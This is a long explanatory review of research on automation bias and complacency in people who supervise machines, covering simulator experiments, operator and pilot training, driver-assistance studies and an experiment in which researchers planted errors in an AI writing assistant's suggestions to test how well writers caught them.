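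The second experiment tested this more directly, with 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis from the aid, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the reading they had opened was much lower. Only one student accepted the diagnosis knowing that the evidence contradicted it, and he could give no clear reason.

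By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. Manzey and colleagues compare what happened with inattentional blindness, in which people miss something directly in front of them because their attention is elsewhere.

The direct evidence for this comes from four people, so it needs some caution. Their answers could also come from faulty memory rather than inattention. A student who had just accepted a diagnosis might have worked out what the nitrogen flow "must" have been and sincerely reported that. The pilots who remembered signs of a fire that never existed may have done something similar. But the reading times from the first experiment don't depend on memory, and they point towards inattention.

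Other experiments found the same problem when people hardly had to move their eyes. Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation*, placed the automated engine gauges on top of the display that participants used for steering, but participants still monitored the automation poorly. In a flight simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), pilots looked at the indicator showing the automation's mode and still made errors about the mode.

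Making information easier to see is therefore not enough to make people use it. A record that someone opened a document or scrolled through a page is also weak evidence that they examined it. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators can copy readings into a log without taking them in. The same may have happened in the Berlin experiments, where people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had checked all the relevant information about as often as they had checked only some of it, or more often.

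The second experiment also complicates the idea that people make more errors the longer a machine has been right. Some students got the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and others after 20. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after the short run and 3 of 22 after the long one. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that two hours may be too short to show how years of reliable service affect an operator.

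### Whether "complacency" explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that sounds like an explanation. They argued that saying "the crew missed the fault because they were complacent" replaces one label with another without breaking the event down into things that anyone could measure. Evidence can't refute the explanation either, if the only sign of complacency is the missed fault it is supposed to explain. They also thought that people applied the term too broadly, to situations far from the experiments in which it arose.

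Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of evidence supports concepts of this kind, including trust in automation and mental workload. Researchers can measure these concepts separately from the outcome and use them to make testable predictions about how people will perform.

In an accident report, where nobody recorded what the operators looked at, "complacency" often adds nothing to the fact that they missed something. The Berlin experiments measured checking before the failure occurred and independently of whether people caught it. But they also partly support the critics, because what looked like a single phenomenon turned out to include skipping a reading, opening it without taking it in, and (in one case) knowing that it contradicted the advice and following the advice anyway. Each of these errors would probably need a different remedy.

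### How much trust has to do with it

How much people trust a machine only partly predicts how much they depend on it, so too much trust may not fully explain what the students and pilots did. A set of slides published by the National Academies distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is what a person does with the automation. The two tend to rise together, but the correlation is often low. According to the slides, trust shouldn't be used as a substitute for measuring dependence, even though it is much easier to ask about.

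Skitka's students underestimated their aid on average. It announced 94% of events, and their average guess was 81%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. It seems that people can know a machine is unreliable without acting on that knowledge when it fails.

Their answers to a questionnaire did have some relation to their errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid had made them more accurate made more errors of both types, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.59 for commissions. Those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.44. (Skitka writes in her discussion that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table imply the opposite.) These correlations are moderate, and the 39 students answered the questions afterwards. Students who caught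 the aid's wrong instructions would remember more of them, so good checking could have caused their low opinion of the aid, rather than the other way around.

Manzey and colleagues measured both trust and checking throughout their second experiment. Among students who had not yet seen the aid fail, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. Another group received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned, and they continued to open 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% in the group that had seen no early failure. Trust ratings taken after the recovery would have missed this difference.

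Psychologists have also tried to identify people who are prone to complacency before they use a machine. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a new questionnaire for this purpose, tested on 475 people online. Its developers considered the standard questionnaire, by then 25 years old, out of date. One of the new questionnaire's two scales measures attitudes towards using automation to lighten one's workload. A person with too much to do might score highly on this scale while having very little trust in the machine's reliability.

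Some apparent effects of trust may instead come from how noticeable a machine's errors are. A person who responds to a false alarm usually finds out that it was false, but a missed alarm may go unnoticed, so the two errors can affect behaviour differently even if people's general opinion of the machine stays the same. Earlier work had not settled whether such differences come from noticeability or trust, so Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) set up an experiment on avoiding drone collisions, reported in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*.

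## Has teaching operators how a machine works made them better at supervising it?

In the Berlin experiments, Manzey and colleagues spent a first session of four and a half hours teaching engineering students about the simulated life-support system they would supervise and letting them practise on it. Every student then passed a test on identifying and managing the possible faults. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis.

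The lessons mainly covered the plant and its faults, so a better explanation of the mechanism, or of the aid itself, might have helped. Researchers have tried explaining the mechanism to operators of simple devices, simulated plants, aircraft and cars. They have also tried giving plain warnings and having trainees watch the automation fail. The results depend a good deal on what the trainees had to do afterwards.

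### Learning what is inside the box

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes two strong and opposite intuitions about explaining to users how a device works. One is that the explanation must be very valuable. The other is that it hardly matters, since almost everybody can dial an overseas call and very few people know how the telephone system works. Some large manufacturers of word processors had apparently followed the second intuition and left such explanations out of their manuals. Many customers learned to use the machines in a reasonable time, but many of their errors seemed to come from not knowing how the machines worked.

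Kieras and Bovair built a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and some indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Twenty people learned the operating procedures by rote. Another twenty first learned that the panel controlled a beam weapon on the starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. They studied a diagram in which power flowed from the ship to a booster, and then to two accumulators that stored energy. The knob connected one accumulator to the weapon, and the matching button fired it. The lesson explained which parts fed which, but not how any of them worked inside.

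Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In a second experiment, ten other people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Half of them had studied the diagram.

| | Studied the diagram | No diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct trials, all tests | 80% | 67% |
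| Correct trials, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken where possible, one week later | 48% | 16% |
| Actions per malfunction, first run (second experiment) | 9.2 | 23.1 |
| Actions per malfunction, last run (second experiment) | 8.4 | 8.2 |

Knowing the diagram helped people find shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately put needless steps into some of the procedures. For example, if the booster's light stays off after the power comes on, nothing further along can work, so a person who sees this can report the fault at once. But people were taught to set the knob and press the firing button first. A week later, those who knew the diagram were three times as likely to leave out such steps, although nobody had shown them how.

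The second experiment is even stronger evidence that knowing the mechanism helps. When the device first broke down, people without the diagram tried an average of 46.6 actions, compared with 9.8 for people with it. Many of those actions could not have worked, such as pressing the firing button with the power off. Each group had only five people, and the informed group kept the diagram in view throughout, but the difference is too large to dismiss. With practice, the difference disappeared and both groups needed about eight actions by the last run, so the explanation mostly spared people a period of trial and error.

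The explanation also made training longer. In the first experiment, people needed an average of 1,141 seconds to learn the diagram and pass a test on it. They then learned the procedures about 760 seconds faster than the rote group, so their training took about six minutes longer overall. The extra time might be worthwhile for someone who will use a device for years.

In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapon didn't fire. Someone who reasons from the diagram can conclude that power reached the accumulator, so the weapon itself must be broken and the other accumulator won't help. Most people tried the other accumulator anyway, including about 80% of those who had studied the diagram and had the knowledge to rule it out. A week later, only 11% of the informed group handled this fault correctly, compared with 21% of the rote group. Kieras and Bovair suggest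 that people had simplified the malfunction procedures into a habit of always trying the other accumulator. An extra button press did no harm, so perhaps they had no reason to think harder.

The informed group also reported more often that the device was broken without pressing the firing button to check. This mistake accounted for 28% of their errors but only 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 50 cases against 15, even though the informed group made far fewer errors overall. Kieras and Bovair take this as evidence that a model of a device can impair some aspects of performance. A person who can reason about a machine can reach a wrong conclusion and see no need to test it.

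In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras argues that knowledge of a device helps people by letting them infer the exact steps for operating it. Knowing the device's overall function, or the principles it is based on, is unimportant by comparison. For example, learning how accumulators store energy would not show a user which button to press. On this account, whether an explanation connects with the controls and lights in front of the user matters more than how deep it is.

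These experiments are good evidence about operating a device but weak evidence about supervising one. The panel had no automation, and nobody had to watch it while doing something else. In the second experiment, Kieras and Bovair told people that the device would sometimes break down. When it did, the light didn't flash, so the person knew straight away that something was wrong.

### Theory and rules in process plants

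Results from simulated factories give less support for teaching theory. In *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (Morris and Rouse, 1985), participants ran a simulated production process called PLANT, keeping up production while they diagnosed failures. One group received only minimal instructions. A second also received operating guidelines, a third received the instructions plus principles describing how parts of the process affect one another over time, and a fourth received all three.

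A written test at the end confirmed that the groups had learned different things. But the instructions made no difference to how much people produced or how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures. The diagnosis result is more surprising, because one would expect principles to help with failures that no procedure covers. However, the groups with guidelines controlled the plant more steadily.

Kieras's account may explain why this result differs from that of the *Star Trek* experiments, in which an explanation helped people most when they met something new. In those experiments, the diagram led almost directly to a choice of switch, but an operator who knows that the level in one tank eventually affects the flow into another still has to work out what to do about it, and how soon, while the plant keeps running. Another possibility is that there was an effect, but it was too small for the experiment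 to detect.

Donald Broadbent had noticed a similar gap in 1977, when he asked people to control a simple computer model of a city's transport system. How well they controlled it was unrelated to how well they answered questions about how it worked.

Another experiment from 1977, reported in *Diagnosis of plant failures from a control panel*, compared teaching theory with teaching rules for diagnosis. It followed earlier work on a plant simulator, described in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels* (1975). Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan trained three groups to identify faults from control-panel readings. One group got no account of the plant, another got a simplified account of how it worked, and the third learned some rules for diagnosing faults. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On faults they had never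 seen, the group taught rules did best, and the group taught theory did no better than the group taught nothing about the plant.

Operators could apply the rules while looking at the panel. For example, a high level in a vessel combined with a low flow in the pipe leaving it points to a failed pump or a valve stuck shut. Anyone who understands vessels and pumps could in principle derive this, so the rule contains some of the theory, but an operator who has the rule only needs to check two readings. In the terms used for the thermostat, people taught the rules got failure knowledge, while people taught the theory got a structural model and had to work out the failures themselves.

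Shepherd, one of the 1977 researchers, later gave practical reasons why companies teach theory anyway. In *Training Process Control Skills* (1992), a paper for chemical engineers, he writes that a course that dilutes the physics and chemistry behind a plant's design is easy to produce and to fit into a block of classroom time. He sees some use in such courses because they teach people the names of the equipment, help to justify safety measures, and can motivate trainees if taught well. But skill develops when people apply knowledge to practical problems, so he considers it unsatisfactory to teach all the theory first and hope that trainees will use it on the simulator later. Bainbridge had doubted classroom theory for much the same reason.

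Learning by practice is difficult in an industrial plant. Shepherd points out that crucial events are rare, that mistakes by unskilled people can be dangerous, and that the process may take hours to respond, so a trainee may wait a long time to find out whether an action was right. A simulator can solve these problems, but companies rarely buy more than one, and each trainee may get only a short time on it.

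Shepherd also warns that trainees can do well in practice sessions for the wrong reason. Operators who learn to recognise the pattern of readings for each fault will identify those faults correctly but may be helpless when a new one occurs, whereas those who analyse the readings with rules can transfer the skill to faults that are not routine. Instructors therefore need to watch how trainees reach a diagnosis, as well as whether it is correct. Shepherd is arguing from learning theory and reports no new data, but the advice fits the 1977 result. It is also a reason for caution about what an AI literacy course could achieve if it explained how a model works but never asked anybody to find an error.

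### Pilots who did not understand their automation

The best argument for teaching operators how a machine works comes from cases where they did not know enough. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods had experienced airline pilots fly a simulated trip designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system, a computer that can navigate an aircraft and control its path. The system has many modes, such as holding an altitude or climbing to a new one, and it can change modes without a direct command from the pilot. Most of the pilots' difficulties came from losing track of the active mode and from not fully understanding how the system's functions fitted together.

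These gaps are hard to notice in everyday work. A pilot can fly for years using only the few modes that routine flights require and never learn what the others do. The missing knowledge matters when something unusual happens and the pilot has little time to think.

The 2013 Boeing 777 accident in San Francisco is an example. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report (2014), the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that he expected would help it descend. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the automation began a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the speed, but he believed it still would. The speed fell well below its target, and the aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway.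 Three of the 307 people on board died.

The investigators listed the complexity of the automation as one contributing factor, and said Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had described it inadequately. If the pilot had known about this mode, he might have set the throttle himself, or at least watched the speed more closely.

But the three pilots in the cockpit did not need to understand the throttle's modes to see that the aircraft was too slow, because the airspeed was on the displays in front of them. For a crucial part of the approach, nobody checked whether the automatic throttle was controlling the speed. The board included inadequate monitoring of airspeed in its statement of the probable cause, and attributed it to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A lesson on throttle modes would have corrected the pilot's false belief about the automatic throttle,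 but it is much less clear whether it would also have made a tired and busy crew look at the airspeed.

### Drivers and cruise control

Researchers can test this more directly with cars, because they can decide what each driver learns. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind other traffic. Its limits vary between systems. It may, for example, fail to respond to a stationary vehicle or lose track of the car ahead on a bend.

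Gaspar, Carney and colleagues (2021) found in *Mapping drivers' mental models of adaptive cruise control to performance* that, in a simulator, drivers with a better mental model of the system responded faster when it reached one of its limits. This result supports teaching, but it concerns fairly specific knowledge of what the system can and cannot handle, which a driver can have without knowing how a radar measures distance.

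Operators may also forget what they learn about a machine's limits. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (2013), Beggiato and Krems gave three groups of drivers different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system. One description was correct, one left out the problems that drivers would meet, and one included problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same simulated motorway three times over six weeks. The groups' mental models converged on the correct one. Problems that drivers had read about but never experienced tended to drop out of their mental models.

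It was good that the warnings about invented problems faded. But over six weeks, a driver could not tell a real problem that occurs once in several years from an invented one, and a warning about it could fade too. An owner who reads in the manual that the car may ignore a stationary lorry, and then drives for a year without meeting one, may no longer be thinking of the warning when one appears.

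Drivers given a description of the system that left out its real problems lost trust in it and did not regain that trust during the study. Trust grew among drivers who knew about the problems beforehand. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to be honest about failures. It is less clear whether that honesty improves oversight, because a driver who stays calm about a failure because the manual mentioned it won't necessarily watch the road more closely afterwards.

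No driver could remember a complete list of the limits of an advanced driver assistance system (ADAS). DeGuzman and Donmez (2022) compared a lesson on these limits with a lesson on the driver's responsibility for the car. They concluded, in the words of their title, that "drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations". A driver who keeps watching the road can respond to a hazard without knowing in advance that the car will ignore it. This approach is attractive because nobody has to foresee every failure, but it works only if drivers pay attention when told to.

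### Telling people to check

Such instructions have a rather poor record. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) gave students different instructions before a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind.

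The difference may arise because a wrong instruction gives the student something to be suspicious of. A student who has just learned about automation bias may remember to compare the instruction with the gauges. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing reminds the student of the lesson.

The partial success did not carry over to professionals. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier and colleagues studied 48 airline pilots in a simulator. They tried explicit training about automation bias and on-display prompts to verify what the automation reported. Neither had any effect on errors. Crews of two did no better than pilots flying alone in the earlier study, and some again remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit. But the prompts were about as direct as a reminder can be, and they appeared during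 the flight, when the pilots could still act on them.

Reminders can make people look without making them respond. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people drive highly reliable automated cars on a test track for about half an hour, until an obstacle appeared that the car would not avoid. The drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers expected the car to deal with it. They closely resemble the students in Berlin who opened the right reading and failed to notice what it showed, although the drivers probably saw the obstacle clearly and failed to realise that they had to act.

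More practice with the automation doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation Induced Complacency*, gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation in a flight simulation. Constant high reliability still made people more complacent. If the automation works correctly throughout, an extra half hour of practice may even teach trainees that checking is unnecessary.

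Even trained pilots and air traffic controllers have sometimes done worse with an automated aid than without one. Galster and Parasuraman (2001) found that experienced private pilots with instrument ratings detected fewer engine malfunctions with an automated alerting system than without it. In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave fully qualified air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. The aid improved their performance while it was reliable, but when it failed, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers who had been working without it. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a study by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or tail. Aids that identified the type of icing helped pilots when the aids were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots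 often followed them even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice, and did worse than pilots who had no aid. The effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do.

Schriver, Morrow and colleagues (2008) found that when a failure was present, expert pilots gave more attention to the cues that mattered for diagnosing it, and that people who did so made more accurate decisions. Professional skill therefore seems to help once there are signs of trouble, but it does not reliably protect people when a machine that is usually right makes an error without obvious signs.

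### Meeting a failure during training

Trainees can also learn about a machine's mistakes by seeing some. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people on an earlier version of the life-support simulation. All of them knew that the diagnostic aid could make mistakes. During training, half saw it give some wrong diagnoses, and the rest saw only correct ones.

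Seeing the aid go wrong made participants less complacent. They checked more of the information needed to verify its later diagnoses, but still not all of it. About one participant in five followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid gave one, and these participants had generally checked too little.

The kind of failure trainees experience matters. In a related study, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) let trainees experience an aid that failed to raise an alarm when something had gone wrong. This didn't make them check its diagnoses more carefully, and, according to Manzey and colleagues, 75% of the participants followed a wrong diagnosis. A likely reason is that learning that the aid can miss a fault gives people no particular reason to doubt its diagnosis when it reports one. If so, people take a fairly narrow lesson from a failure, and a trainer would need to include each type of failure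 that trainees should look out for.

Manzey and colleagues followed this up in their second 2012 experiment, in which the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well as at the end. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had.

Both groups had heard that the aid was imperfect, so experiencing an early failure had an effect beyond that of the warning. Students who experienced one also checked more thoroughly throughout the session, so it seems to have done more than make them readier to reject whatever they saw.

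The result is statistically significant but not very secure, because only 11 students made the error. If one student in each group had behaved differently, giving 8 errors against 3, the usual test would not have found a significant difference. The result agrees with the 2008 experiment, which makes it more believable, but both experiments come from Manzey's group and use much the same task.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that two feedback loops explain why one failure does more than a clear warning. Each time the aid is right, trust grows and checking seems a little less worthwhile. If the person then checks less and nothing bad happens, the saved effort rewards the omission and encourages them to check even less. Other researchers have called this "learned carelessness". A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one, as the slow recovery of the students' trust suggests.

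People who are only warned before the session know that checking might help at some point, but each correct diagnosis afterwards suggests that it wasn't needed that time. They also don't experience the consequences of an aid's errors, which the simulation made obvious. If a student ordered the wrong repair, the warning light stayed red, and the student had to keep controlling the affected system by hand until a correct repair was complete.

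These experiments were too short to show how long the benefit lasts. It may fade somewhat, since the drivers gradually forgot about problems they never met. But those drivers had only read about the problems, while the students had experienced one, so the students' benefit may last longer. Pilots repeat emergency practice in simulators partly because nobody assumes the benefit of one session will last a whole career.

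### Knowing how to find a fault and thinking to look for one

In Manzey's first experiment, the wrong diagnosis came near the end of the fourth of five blocks of work. For the last block, the researchers took the aid away, and all the students had to diagnose faults by hand. Those who had used an aid identified about as many faults correctly as they had before they got it, and did so faster, so two hours with the aid had not damaged their ability to diagnose. This group included the 18 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Since nearly all the students without an aid had solved the same fault, most of the 18 could probably have solved it too if they had not been given an answer.

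A person can therefore be good at diagnosing a known problem but poor at checking whether there is one. Teaching people how a machine works has mostly made them better at diagnosing known problems. The people with the *Star Trek* diagram knew to use it because the light had failed to flash. An operator who sees a plausible diagnosis, or a pilot who believes that the throttle is holding the speed, has no such signal to prompt them to use what they know.

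The two abilities aren't completely separate, because knowledge can sometimes tell people where to look. On Kieras and Bovair's panel, the main accumulator had an indicator light and the secondary one did not. Anybody who knew the diagram could work out that the panel wouldn't show a failure of the secondary accumulator, and that the only way to detect one was to try it. Similarly, a pilot who knows that the throttle has a mode in which it doesn't respond to airspeed has a reason to check the airspeed whenever that mode comes on. In both cases, the useful part of the explanation shows where the machine can fail without anyone noticing. Even then, somebody who has learned the relevant fact may not think of it at the right moment, as happened with the people who kept trying the other accumulator.

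## What happened when writers were taught how their AI assistant works?

Airline pilots and plant operators usually train for months before supervising a machine alone, while someone new to a writing assistant may watch a short video or get no training at all. To test the effect of such a video, Rismani and colleagues showed 48 people one of two videos about the same assistant and then had them write a job application with it. One video taught people how to use the assistant. The other covered the same material and also explained how the assistant produces its suggestions.

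The researchers predicted that people who saw the second video would ask for more suggestions, give the assistant more instructions, edit more, let fewer mistakes through and write better letters. They had some reason to expect this, since Kulesza and colleagues had found that people who learned how a music recommender worked were more satisfied with its choices.

### A letter with planted mistakes

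Of the 295 people who filled in a screening form, 72 qualified because they had written cover letters before, used English every day in their work or studies, and were at most slightly familiar with AI writing assistants. Rismani and colleagues wanted novices because experienced users would already have their own mental models. The 48 who took part were about 24 years old on average and rated their English highly, although only 26 were native speakers. The researchers randomly assigned 24 people to each video.

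All participants came to the laboratory, partly so that nobody could use another AI tool unnoticed. After the video, they tried out the platform, could ask questions, and took a seven-question quiz about how it worked. They then had 15 minutes, plus 5 more on request, to write a letter of about 300 words for a customer service job at an invented company. They wrote as themselves and had to include at least one personal experience.

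The suggestions came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. The researchers altered the software to send two of every five suggestions back to the model and ask it to rewrite them with exactly one grammatical or spelling mistake near the beginning. An example of such a mistake would be "My years in retail has taught me patience." They chose grammar and spelling because people largely agree on what is a mistake, and anybody who spots one can fix it in seconds. An invented fact or an unsuitable tone would have been harder to score. However, the results may not carry over to invented facts, which a language model is far more likely to produce on its own.

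### What the longer video taught

The how-to-use video lasted just under four minutes, and the video explaining how the tool works lasted just under nine. In the extra five minutes, viewers learned that a language model generates a set of suggestions, and that the software filters them and combines the draft with anything the writer types into a separate Instruction Box. They also saw examples of different opening sentences leading to different suggestions. The outline of the longer video includes nothing about when or how suggestions go wrong.

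The quiz gives some idea of what people learned from the videos. On its three questions about the mechanism, participants averaged 1.2 correct answers after the shorter how-to-use video and 2.4 after the longer mechanism video. The biggest gap was on whether the software filters suggestions before displaying them, which 21% of the how-to-use group and 79% of the mechanism group answered correctly. The gap on whether suggestions are likely continuations of the text (75% and 92%) was not statistically significant (p = .125).

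Most of the how-to-use group already knew, or guessed, the answer to the item most directly about how a language model works. The groups differed mainly in what they knew about the software around the model. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to give anybody a truly structural model of such an opaque system, and that participants probably absorbed the explanation to different degrees. Their experiment compares people who knew very little about the mechanism with people who knew somewhat more.

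That extra knowledge was also of little use for this task. Language models seldom make grammatical mistakes, and the planted ones came from an additional step that participants had no reason to suspect. A writer who reasoned well from the longer video would have expected few or no grammatical mistakes. Unlike Kieras and Bovair's diagram, which showed people which switch to use, nothing in the video helped participants find the errors.

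### Mistakes accepted and mistakes left in

The table scales the main results to a 300-word letter. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two videos had the same effect, and researchers conventionally call a gap significant when p is below .05. Where Rismani and colleagues tested for a gap in only one direction, the table gives the p-value for a gap in either direction.

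| | How-to-use group | Mechanism group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions | 21 | 22 | .41 |
| Requests that ended with an accepted suggestion | 65% | 69% | .51 |
| Characters deleted soon after accepting, relative to accepted text | 17% | 18% | .87 |
| Share of the letter typed by the writer | 61% | 58% | .61 |
| Accepted suggestions with a grammatical mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
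| Faulty suggestions accepted | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
| Corrections proposed by Grammarly for the final letter | 4.8 | about 7 | .025 |

The predicted differences in how people controlled the assistant did not appear. The two groups asked for suggestions about equally often, accepted about two thirds of them, and typed around 60% of the letter themselves. They did differ in how many of the assistant's mistakes they accepted.

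Two of every five suggestions contained mistakes, so a writer who ignored the mistakes would accept faulty suggestions about 40% of the time. Both groups were far below that, so both were screening for mistakes. In the how-to-use group, 14.6% of acceptances went to the two faulty suggestions on the screen, or 7.3% to each, and 85.4% went to the three clean ones, or 28.5% to each. A faulty suggestion was therefore about 0.26 times as likely to be accepted as a clean one. The same calculation gives 0.44 for the mechanism group, which means that people who had learned about the mechanism also avoided mistakes, but less strictly.

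In a 300-word letter, this is a modest difference of roughly two faulty suggestions versus three, out of 14 or 15 accepted.

The mechanism group's results look more like a reduced ability to tell good suggestions from bad (lower sensitivity) than a greater readiness to accept any suggestion (a shift in the criterion). Multiplying the averages shows that, roughly, a clean suggestion on the screen had about an 18% chance of going into the letter in either group, while a faulty one had a chance of about 5% in the how-to-use group and 8% in the mechanism group. The signal detection formulas don't quite apply, because a writer who passes over one clean suggestion to use another has not made an error.

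Writers can accept a faulty suggestion and fix it afterwards, so accepting one isn't in itself a failure of oversight. In interviews, some participants said they did this, while others said they avoided suggestions with mistakes. None described knowingly leaving a mistake in. To measure the errors that remained, Rismani and colleagues ran the final letters through Grammarly, a commercial checking program, and counted its proposed corrections to grammar, spelling and punctuation. The mechanism group's letters had more proposed corrections, by 0.67 standard deviations. If the letters varied about as much in both groups, that is around two more corrections in 300 words.

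The mechanism group had accepted about one and a half more faulty suggestions per letter, so unrepaired planted mistakes could account for most of those two corrections. But Grammarly also counts writers' own mistakes, and the writers typed more than half of each letter. Rismani and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining errors the software had planted, which is a significant gap because only the planted errors show how well writers oversaw the assistant.

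In other respects, the two groups' letters were similar in quality. Two of the researchers rated them from 1 to 5 for relevance, flow and tone, and no difference between the groups was larger than 0.17 points. Both groups felt in control and felt that the letter was their own. In interviews, they attributed their sense of control to features of the platform, such as being able to choose when to ask for suggestions and to reject all of them. The mechanism group found the assistant easier to use, rating it 4.38 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.88 in the other group, but the difference did not meet the stricter threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set for the survey.

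### How firm the result is

Rismani and colleagues describe a "backfiring effect" in the paper's abstract. In the discussion, however, they write that readers should interpret the differences cautiously, and that the differences suggest a subtle shift in how people used the system, not a strong causal effect. The second description is preferable for several reasons.

The pilot study pointed the other way. Among its eight participants, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the how-to-use group contained mistakes, against 11% in the mechanism group. The researchers used this gap to decide how many people the main experiment needed, and the main experiment then produced a gap of 8 percentage points in the opposite direction. The pilot doesn't refute the later result. If it had four people per group, who varied as much as the later participants did, a gap of about 10 points in either direction would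 be quite ordinary. But counting the pilot's participants together with the others would shrink the 8-point gap to about 5. (The researchers also refined the videos during piloting, so the two samples may not have seen quite the same thing.)

Rismani and colleagues used a one-sided test on the final letters. Such a test looks for a difference in only one direction, which halves the p-value, and is legitimate when researchers choose the direction in advance. They had predicted fewer errors in the mechanism group, but a test in that direction would give a p-value close to 1. Their one-sided test was significant only because they ran it in the direction the data turned out to favour. A two-sided test doubles the p-value to about .025, which is still below .05, so the conclusion holds.

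Their sample-size calculation suggests that they had planned a one-sided test from the start. They calculated that they needed 19 people per group, which fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test for an effect as large as the pilot's would need about 24, but they had scheduled 24 anyway to allow for missing data.

The researchers described the analyses of accepted suggestions as exploratory and did not correct them for the number of tests. Testing many outcomes will produce some p-values below .05 by chance, and this experiment had more than a dozen outcomes. A strict correction for just the three error measures would lower the threshold to about .017. Only the number of faulty suggestions accepted per word would meet that threshold, and only narrowly, though the correction is too strict for measures that overlap as much as these do.

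The estimates are also very imprecise. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 16 points for the 8-point gap. For errors in the final letters, the interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations, which includes both a barely noticeable effect and a very large one.

Chance also put fewer native English speakers in the mechanism group, 10 of 24 against 16 of 24. People writing in a second language may be slower to notice a wrong verb form. Rismani and colleagues reported that native language had no significant effect on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, and that it did not significantly change the effect of the videos. The second finding concerns whether the longer video affected native and non-native speakers differently, so it can't show whether the imbalance helped to produce the gap.

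A more relevant analysis, in an appendix, takes native language into account and finds no significant effect of the video on faulty suggestions per word (p = .073) or on the faulty share of accepted suggestions (p = .132). For faulty suggestions per word, part of the change from .015 to .073 comes from using a different kind of test. For the faulty share, comparable tests give p-values of about .05 without language, based on an ordinary t-test on the published figures, and .132 with it.

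Even so, the imbalance probably explains only a small part of the 8-point gap. The groups' shares of native speakers differed by 25 percentage points, so the imbalance could produce the whole gap only if non-native speakers accepted faulty suggestions at a rate 32 points higher than native speakers. The figures in the appendix imply a difference of very roughly five points, which would account for one or two points of the gap.

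Native language could matter more for the final letters, because people also make mistakes in sentences they type themselves. If non-native speakers made, say, three more errors per letter, the imbalance would explain almost one of the two additional corrections. Rismani and colleagues report no analysis of the final letters that accounts for native language.

This is weak evidence that the longer video made people worse at catching mistakes, but considerably stronger evidence that it did not make them much better. The researchers had planned for a benefit as large as the 11 points in the pilot, which is very hard to reconcile with the results from the 48 people. Even if the apparent harm disappears in a larger experiment, these results count against the assumption that a short lesson on how the assistant works will improve checking.

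### Did the writers trust the assistant too much?

If the harm is real, overtrust may explain it. Rismani and colleagues favour this explanation, which is that people relied on the assistant more than its quality justified because they felt they understood it. They offer it as a useful way of looking at the results and say explicitly that it is not definitive.

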